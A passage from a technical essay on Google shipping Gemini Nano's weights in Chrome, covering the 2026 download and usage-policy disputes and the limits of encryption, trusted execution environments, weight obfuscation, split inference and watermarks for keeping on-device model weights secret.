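Google's later distribution choices are the best available evidence of how much the copying bothered it. Google had almost two years between the first uploads and the general release, and it replaced the model at least once in that time. If it had seen the copies as a serious problem, it could have changed how Chrome stored the file before sending it to many more people. Instead, copying the model became easier, because it no longer required a pre-release browser.

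### The 2026 dispute over downloads

In the week of the general release, many people who had never heard of the Prompt API learned that Chrome had downloaded a file of several gigabytes to their computers by default, without asking. Rumours spread that it was a virus or spyware, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026).

According to Google's developer documentation, the model download starts when a website or extension first uses the API. But Chrome's own scam detection runs on the same model, which probably explains why people who had never visited such a site also received the file.

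Google replied that the model powered scam detection and other features without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome would remove it automatically if the computer ran low on resources. It added that in February it had started rolling out a setting to turn the model off. The setting deletes the file and stops Chrome from downloading it again. In its statement, Google did not explain why it hadn't asked users first.

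Two days later, many people still didn't have the setting, according to Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026). They had to disable the same two flags that developers had turned on in 2024 to get the model, then delete the folder by hand. If they deleted only the folder, Chrome would download the file again. A later update could also reset the flags.

In July, Hamilton (2026) asked in *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs* whether the file was really a problem. In August, Google updated its help page for ordinary users to say that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space before it will download its local models, although they take up only about 4 GB. Kerns pointed out that 20 GB is a lot for a laptop with a 128 GB disk. On his Mac, Chrome took up about 1.5 GB with the AI features off, less than half the size of the models.

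The 20 GB figure was less of a change than it seemed, since Google had asked developers for 22 GB from the start of the 2024 preview. Google's response addressed the complaints, which were about disk space and consent. The off switch lets people remove weights.bin, but it doesn't stop anyone from keeping a copy.

### Mozilla's objection to the usage rules

The Prohibited Use Policy became controversial again when Google proposed the Prompt API as a web standard. Jake Archibald of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that developers had to agree to the policy before using the API, and that the policy bans some legal uses, such as generating "disturbing" content. In a press report reposted on kitty.ly, he calls this "a worrying precedent" that could lead to more web features with browser-specific rules.

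Google's documentation for the Prompt API tells developers to acknowledge the policy, although the code examples on the same page include no step for doing so. Web features don't normally come with such conditions. For example, a developer can show a picture in Chrome without first accepting Google's rules about acceptable pictures. Google can also change the rules by itself, as it did in December 2024 with its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), while the API was still experimental.

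Archibald's other main concern was compatibility. Two models can respond differently to the same prompt, so he expected developers to write prompts that worked well with Nano but badly in other browsers. He thought this would put Apple and Mozilla under pressure to license Nano from Google. Brian Grinstead, also of Mozilla, had raised this possibility in an earlier argument about Google's writing tools for websites. As quoted in *Mozilla frets about Google's push to build AI into Chrome*, he accepted that Mozilla could try shipping Chrome's model in Firefox, but said this was "not how the web platform is meant to work". Hobbyists had taken weights.bin from Chrome and distributed it on a small scale, but Mozilla would have needed Google's permission to distribute it to millions of people.

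CyberInsider reports that Archibald was responding to Mike Wasserman, a Chrome engineer who had encouraged people to keep experimenting with the API despite the criticism. When the release came up for approval, Chrome's engineers defended the design mainly on grounds of compatibility. Grant wrote that "the browser picks the model" and repeated Google's usual argument that a shared model saves users repeated downloads. Rick Byers, who helped approve the release, compared differences between models to differences in browser speed. Browser makers compete on how fast their browsers run web pages but agree on shared tests, and he thought the same could work for language models. He was also willing to let Chrome break existing websites if they came to depend on the quirks of one model. None of the replies to Bogadi addressed the usage rules.

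Microsoft had doubts too, although it had helped develop the API and planned to offer it in its Edge browser with a different model. On 30 April 2026, hours before a deadline for version 148, Alex Russell of the Edge team proposed returning the API to a trial. He worried that websites would break when the model changed, and he saw little public evidence that developers wanted the feature. Byers replied that the new version had already reached some users and that Google normally reserved its emergency switch for serious harm. Google went ahead with the release, and Microsoft kept the API off in Edge except for its own trial. MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, records that two browser vendors oppose the specification.

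On 22 May the group that approves new web features for Chromium asked the Chrome team what it could do about compatibility in the next three to six months. Among other things, the group wanted Chromium to have a fully open-source version that performed about as well as Chrome's, so that smaller browser makers wouldn't have to find a comparable model themselves. It also asked how large the gap was between Nano and Gemma, Google's open model, for the ways websites were using the API. If Gemma was good enough, Chromium could include a model that anyone was allowed to copy. The group made these requests to help other browsers and didn't mention the copies of Nano.

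### LiteRT-LM, Gemma and Chrome's current model

By then, Google had already published some of what people had lacked when they tried to convert the 2024 file. In September 2025, Chen and Iyengar announced that developers could work directly with LiteRT-LM, the open-source engine that runs Nano in Chrome. Developers had previously used it through simpler interfaces such as MediaPipe's. The first public version left out some of the optimisations Google described.

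Chrome needs only one large model file because its engine, LiteRT-LM, loads a single base model for all of the browser's features. Each task has its own session, which stores the conversation so far and can add a small adapter. If two tasks start with the same long instructions, the engine processes these once and copies the session. Copying takes less than 10 milliseconds because the new session shares the original's data, and the engine duplicates a piece of that data only when one of the sessions is about to change it.

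Chen and Iyengar wrote that the release was meant to let developers build systems suited to their own products. They don't mention the copied weights. Google's invitation to use the engine suggests that it wasn't trying to stop people from running Nano outside Chrome.

Google also made Nano's newer design public through its open models. The version of Nano that Google announced in May 2025 shares its architecture with Gemma 3n, so the published code for Gemma 3n contains most of the details that QuietImpostor and others had to guess in 2024, such as the number of attention heads. Google publishes only Gemma's weights, but someone with a copy of the newer Nano could probably adapt the Gemma 3n code to run it.

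This closer relationship probably had little to do with the copying, because the first Gemma models came out before the first known upload of Nano and already had much in common with it. Sharing a design presumably saves work, since Google's engineers can tune one engine for both families. It also makes a copy of Nano less interesting, which may be another reason why Google took no action against the old copies.

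In April 2026, Google released two small versions of Gemma 4 for phones and two much larger ones. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* that Google added a version with 12 billion weights in June, for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory. Chrome requires the same amount of memory to run Nano without a suitable graphics processor.

Gemma 4 may be coming to Chrome too. In the argument over the May release, Grant mentioned that Gemma 4 had just come out and told readers to "stay tuned". By August, Baheux and colleagues had put a guide online for members of the preview programme on testing Gemma 4 with the Prompt API. Google had reached Gemini Nano 4 on phones by then. Li (2026) reported the first supported devices that month, after the Pixel 11 launched, in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*.

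It is less clear which model desktop Chrome now installs for ordinary users. The latest model the Chrome team is known to have confirmed is Gemini Nano 3, in May 2026. The variant sizes in Google's November documentation don't identify the model, since both Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 come in versions called E2B and E4B. Users can see the size of the model on their own computer at chrome://on-device-internals.

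## Can a browser keep model weights secret?

Keeping Gemini Nano's weights secret would mean protecting a file from Chrome's own users, whereas browser security normally protects users from other people, such as the operators of malicious websites. A user who wants to copy the file controls the computer, can install any software on it and can take as long as they need. Chrome runs under that user's account and has to read the file to use the model, so the user can generally read it too.

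Browser makers don't try to defend against someone in this position. According to Chromium's *Security FAQ*, the project doesn't treat physically local attacks as security bugs, including those by malicious software running outside the browser. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) quotes Chromium's explanation that code running as the user "can do anything you can do". Microsoft's Edge team discusses local attacks in *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, a series whose reasoning it says applies to all modern browsers. These policies are about harm to users, not copied models, but in both cases a browser can't enforce a rule against someone who controls the operating system.

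### Integrity and confidentiality

Chrome uses signatures to detect changes to the model file. This protects the file's integrity but not its confidentiality, because a signature doesn't prevent people from reading the file without permission.

Google signs a file by computing its hash and processing the hash with a private key that only Google has. Chrome checks the result with a public key, which anyone may know. Signing leaves the file readable, unlike encryption, which scrambles the contents so that only software with the right key can restore them.

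Chrome checks the signature on the package it downloads and can also check the unpacked files. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a technical account of Chrome 148, describes this second check in more detail than the 2024 copies allowed. The metadata folder contains a signed tree of hashes, made by hashing a file in small blocks and then hashing groups of those hashes until only one is left. Changing a single byte of the weights changes that last hash.

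These checks protect users from altered models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, describes an attack called DeepPayload that added hidden behaviour to models already inside Android apps, without retraining them. It succeeded with 54 of 116 apps.

Chrome's delivery in 2024 protected the weights against tampering but didn't keep them secret on the user's disk, since MediaPipe could load them without modification. Encrypting the download connection would only have hidden them from other people on the network. Hashes can even help people who share copies. *You can finally use the new Prompt API* lists the size and SHA-256 hash of the two model files its author found for Chrome 148, so anyone who gets a copy from a stranger can check that it is genuine.

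### Encrypting the file

Google could have encrypted weights.bin and put the key in Chrome. This would have blocked the easiest way to use a copy of the file in 2024, which was to load it into MediaPipe. Decryption would also have taken little computing time. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports decrypting 8 GB of weights in 0.9 seconds on a small Arm computer, so Chrome's current model of about 4 GB would take roughly half a second on the same machine.

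Chrome needs the key as well as the file, which makes the weights hard to keep secret. A key built into Chrome would be the same on every computer, so one person could find it and publish it. Chrome could instead fetch the key from Google each time, but the key would still arrive on the user's computer. Even if nobody found the key, Chrome would have to decrypt the weights into memory to use them, and the computer's owner can read that memory with debugging tools.

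Mobile apps had this problem years before Chrome did. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. It tested for encryption by measuring how random each model file looked, because encrypted data looks almost perfectly random. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41%, did not encrypt their models. Only 26% of those from Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66% of those from the largest of the three stores.

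Sun and colleagues then tried to recover 82 of the encrypted models by running the apps and searching their memory. They triggered the relevant feature for 29 models and recovered 18 of those, or 62% (the paper gives 66%, which doesn't match its own counts). The sample wasn't random, since they chose the Chinese apps partly for their popularity. They also used a deliberately simple tool, so the 11 failures don't show that those models were secure. Because many apps used the same models, the 18 recoveries affected 347 apps.

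One loan app encrypted each of its models and then encrypted the archive that held them, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies about their findings, and five replied. One of the five was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely.

The largest model in the published results was 20 MB, about 1/200 the size of Nano in Chrome 148. Nano's size would make copying slower but wouldn't provide much protection, because the weights have to stay in memory while the model generates text.

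Later studies found similar weaknesses. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Another 2024 study tested DeMistify, a tool that reuses a model by running the necessary parts of the app's own code. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). People took a similar approach when they ran Nano in MediaPipe, letting Google's software handle a format they didn't fully understand.

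The larger 2024 study, however, found that advanced ways of reading models from memory worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps, so encryption would probably have stopped most of the people who copied Nano's folder that year. But once one person extracts the weights, everyone else can download them.

Unusual file formats have a similar effect. A third 2024 study, also in the review, converted 92.6% of 244 TFLite models from real apps to PyTorch. Nano's file was harder to convert, but people could still copy it and run it in MediaPipe.

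Many computers have a security chip that can hold a key without revealing it to software. Google could use this chip to encrypt the model's key separately for each computer, which would make the encrypted file useless on any other machine. The weights would still be exposed on the original computer, because the chip is much too slow to run the model. It would have to give Chrome the model's key, and Chrome would again put the decrypted weights in ordinary memory. Google would also need another method for computers without a suitable chip.

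### Trusted execution environments

To keep the weights out of ordinary memory, Google would have to run the model somewhere the computer's owner can't see, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the main operating system. According to *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025), a TEE protects code and data even when someone has taken over that operating system. Two common types are Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX.

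A TEE would also help against malicious software. *FlexServe* (2026) describes the core of a phone's operating system as large and prone to bugs, and an attacker who takes control of it can steal the weights while the model is running. The owner of a desktop computer can usually do the same without exploiting a bug, because administrator rights are enough.

Wang and colleagues' system, TZ-LLM, runs a complete language model inside TrustZone. They first measured a simple version, using a model with 8 billion weights. It took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt because software in TrustZone could use only the main processor. Starting the model took another 11.6 seconds, including up to 4.2 seconds to free 8 GB of memory in one continuous block, as TrustZone requires.

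TZ-LLM solves most of this by letting the secure area temporarily use the computer's neural processing unit, a processor designed for AI. It also loads the weights in the order the model needs them, so loading and decryption happen during the computation. TZ-LLM took 5% to 28% longer on average to produce the first token than a similarly optimised system without protection, depending on the model and test. It then generated text 1% to 5% more slowly.

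That would be a reasonable tradeoff for a company that controls the whole device. Wang and colleagues could modify the operating system and put a new driver in the secure area, but a browser maker can't normally do this on other people's computers. TZ-LLM also leaves the weights unencrypted in the memory chips, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that use physical equipment to read the weights there.

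Desktop computers are a worse fit for TEEs. Most have Intel or AMD processors, and Intel dropped SGX from its consumer chips in about 2021. SGX also doesn't cover the graphics processor, which Chrome uses to run Nano on most suitable machines. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models in their study used graphics processors, and concluded that moving all the work into a TEE wasn't practical.

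### Disguising weights for the graphics processor

Several research groups have tried to combine a TEE with an ordinary graphics processor. The TEE performs the small steps of the computation and sends the large matrix multiplications to the graphics processor with the weights disguised. For an input X and a weight matrix W, the graphics processor receives a disguised matrix V and returns XV. The TEE then recovers XW from this result.

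Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why this is difficult. The TEE could add a matrix of random numbers, R, to the weights, so that V = W + R. To get the right answer, it would subtract XR from the result:

X(W + R) − XR = XW

This hides the weights well, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the TEE saves no work over doing the original multiplication itself.

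Practical schemes therefore disguise the weights in ways that take little computation to undo. One scheme builds R from two thin matrices, as LoRA does. If the matrices are thin enough, calculating XR takes less than a hundredth of the work of calculating XW. Other schemes shuffle the columns of W, multiply each column by a secret number, or change a small share of the weights.

All of these leave patterns behind. If the TEE doubles a column containing the numbers 3 and 4, for example, the result is 6 and 8, which have the same ratio. Zhou and colleagues used such patterns to reconstruct fine-tuned versions of public models. They compared the disguised columns with the public model's, removed most of the disguise, and repaired the rest with a little training. The reconstructed models performed about as well as the originals. The attack exposed a weakness shared by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO,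 three defences published in 2025.

Zhou and colleagues also propose stronger disguises. In tests on four small models, these reduced the average accuracy of the attacker's copy to about what an attacker could get without seeing the weights. They say they haven't proved these disguises secure in general, and they didn't test them against an attack designed for them.

For Nano, the attack would depend on whether Google made it from a public model. Nano 3 shares its architecture with Gemma 3n, and *You can finally use the new Prompt API* raises the possibility that it is Gemma 3n with some additional training. If so, someone could compare disguised Nano weights with Gemma's, but there would be less to protect, because Google has already published most of what the weights contain. If Google trained Nano separately, the attack might not work.

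Quantisation is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues point out that many of these disguises don't work with quantised weights, and that TSQP avoids this problem by training the model in a special way. Browser makers can't easily drop quantisation, because the download would be far larger.

Some newer graphics processors for data centres have a protected mode, which Zhou and colleagues don't study. Even in that mode, according to *CloakLM* (2026), protecting data as it moves between processors doesn't stop an attacker from reconstructing a model from weights already in the graphics processor's memory. *CloakLM* is about attackers who get access to a company's servers, whereas in Chrome's case the person who wants to copy the weights owns the graphics processor.

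### Keeping part of the model on a server

The reliable way to hide weights from users is to run the whole model on a server. Users could still try to extract the model through repeated queries, a separate problem that *SpliTEE* (2026) excludes from its threat model.

Google could also keep a few of Nano's layers on its servers and send users the rest, so a copied file would be incomplete. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe HybridTEE, a system that divides a model between a secure area on the device and another on a server. Its developers tested it on image-recognition networks, which need one pass per picture. A language model needs a pass for every token, so the computer would have to exchange data with the server each time. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the model could produce at most 20 tokens per second, however fast the computer was.

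Splitting the model would also remove most of Google's reasons for putting it on users' computers, including privacy. The computer would send the server the model's intermediate results instead of the user's text, but these can reveal the input. In another study in the review, researchers reconstructed recognisable pictures from an image network's intermediate results after as many as 42 layers.

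An attacker might also be able to replace the missing layers by training new ones to work with the layers they have. The review lists this as a known way of stealing models. Google could make this harder by keeping more layers on the server, but it would lose more of the benefits of a local model.

### Watermarks

A watermark can help a developer prove where a copy of a model came from, though it doesn't prevent copying. In a simple version, the developer picks a secret set of weights and changes each by one quantisation step, for example from 5 to 6, which has little effect on the model's answers. If the same pattern turns up in another company's product, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. *AttestLLM* (2025) cites EmMark, a watermarking method designed for quantised language models on devices.

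A watermark would have added little in the Nano case, because the uploaders named the model in their titles and the file's hash can identify an exact copy. It would be more useful if somebody converted the weights and sold them under another name, since conversion changes the hash, but it would then have to survive any further quantisation or fine-tuning.

Google could also put a different watermark in each user's file to find out who uploaded a copy. It would then need to prepare and sign a separate file of several gigabytes for each user, or have Chrome add the watermark after the download. In the second case, a user could copy the file before Chrome marked it. Two users could also compare their files to find the differences.

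### Why browsers are a hard case

Chrome sends the same few model files to millions of people, so a defence would have to work against all of them. Automatic updates would help somewhat, because Google could change a key or file format without asking users to do anything. But an update can't remove a copy from someone else's disk, and it would deliver the next model to the same people.

Chrome also has to support many kinds of hardware. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, Chrome 148's hardware test puts each computer into one of seven performance classes. Chrome then chooses between a build of about 4 GB for GPUs and one of about 2.7 GB for CPUs, which is used on computers such as those with less than 3,000 MiB of graphics memory or with graphics hardware that Chrome has blocked. Google would need a defence for every combination of build and hardware it supports. If it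 protected only the newest computers, people could copy the model from an older one, and requiring special hardware would mean fewer people could use the model.

Chrome already includes Widevine, Google's copy protection for streaming video, which is designed to decrypt films in the browser without giving users the files. Streaming services often reserve their best picture quality for devices with hardware protection and can offer lower quality to everyone else. Google could similarly limit a larger model to devices with hardware protection and offer a smaller one elsewhere, but the smaller model would be easier to copy.

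In Chrome 148, the performance test, the model loader and the software that runs the model were in a closed library that Google leaves out of the open-source Chromium code. Programs built from the public code, including the Chromium versions that some Linux distributions build, don't have this library. They never download the model, and the Prompt API reports that it is unavailable, however powerful the computer is.

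This seems to conflict with Chen and Iyengar's 2025 statement that the open-source LiteRT-LM runs Nano in Chrome. LiteRT-LM was optional and off by default in version 148, according to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*. The closed library may share much of its code with LiteRT-LM, but outsiders can't check how much.

In 2024, the closed library made it harder to find out how Chrome ran the model, but anyone with official Chrome could still copy the weights. People who used Chromium on Linux lost the feature. The library would be the obvious place for Google to put a decryption key, because anyone could read a key in Chromium's public code.

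Keeping the weights secret also wouldn't prevent someone from misusing the model without copying it. Fleshman and Lucas found in November 2026 that an intruder who is already on a computer can misuse the model installed there.

### Browsers with open models

Microsoft avoided the problem by using a model whose weights were already public for Edge's AI features. Microsoft (2025) introduced Phi-4-mini in test versions of the browser in May 2025, and its Edge documentation links to the model's public page on Hugging Face. Developers could download the model and study it outside the browser. Another browser maker could also use it under its open licence, without the permission Mozilla would have needed for Nano. Microsoft could publish the weights and still keep the rest of Edge closed, including the software that runs the model.

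Phi-4-mini's main drawback was its size. It needed 5.5 GB of graphics memory, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledged in June that its hardware requirements had limited the number of devices that could run it. Microsoft responded with a smaller model, Aion Instruct, which also works without a graphics processor. Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that it replaced Phi-4-mini in Edge on 19 November. Six days earlier, Al-Joundi (2026) had announced in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* that Windows would move to the same model.

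| | Gemini Nano in Chrome 148 | Phi-4-mini in Edge | Aion Instruct in Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published by the developer | No | Yes | Yes, under the MIT licence |
| Number of weights | Not stated for this version | About 4 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Runs without a graphics processor | Yes, with enough memory | No | Yes |

Open weights also made conversion easier. On the day of the Edge announcement, Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B-GGUF」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026) reported a GGUF version of Aion Instruct and explained how to patch llama.cpp to run it, but nobody seems to have reported a working GGUF version of the 2024 Nano weights.

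Publishing a model's weights lets competitors use them. Microsoft apparently accepted this, and Google has accepted it for Gemma. Google may have reasons to treat Nano differently, such as keeping control of the Gemini name or of how people use the model, but it hasn't explained its choice.

A 2026 proposal, Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser*, would let websites choose the model. A page would request an open-weight model by its ID, and the browwould ask the user for permission. The browser would then run that model or report to the page that it couldn't, without silently substituting another. Several sites could share one copy of the weights, but each would need its own permission.

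Each ID would stand for fixed weights, a fixed tokenizer and default settings, and any changed release would get a new ID. This would address Mozilla's concern about compatibility. It would also make integrity more important than confidentiality, since anyone could read the weights but the browser would have to verify that it had the exact version the page requested.

The proposal leaves open who would maintain the list of models, when browsers could retire old ones, and how to test that a model runs the same way in different browsers. Storage could also be a problem. Chrome's single model already drew complaints about its size in 2026, and five sites that each wanted a different 4 GB model would need 20 GB.
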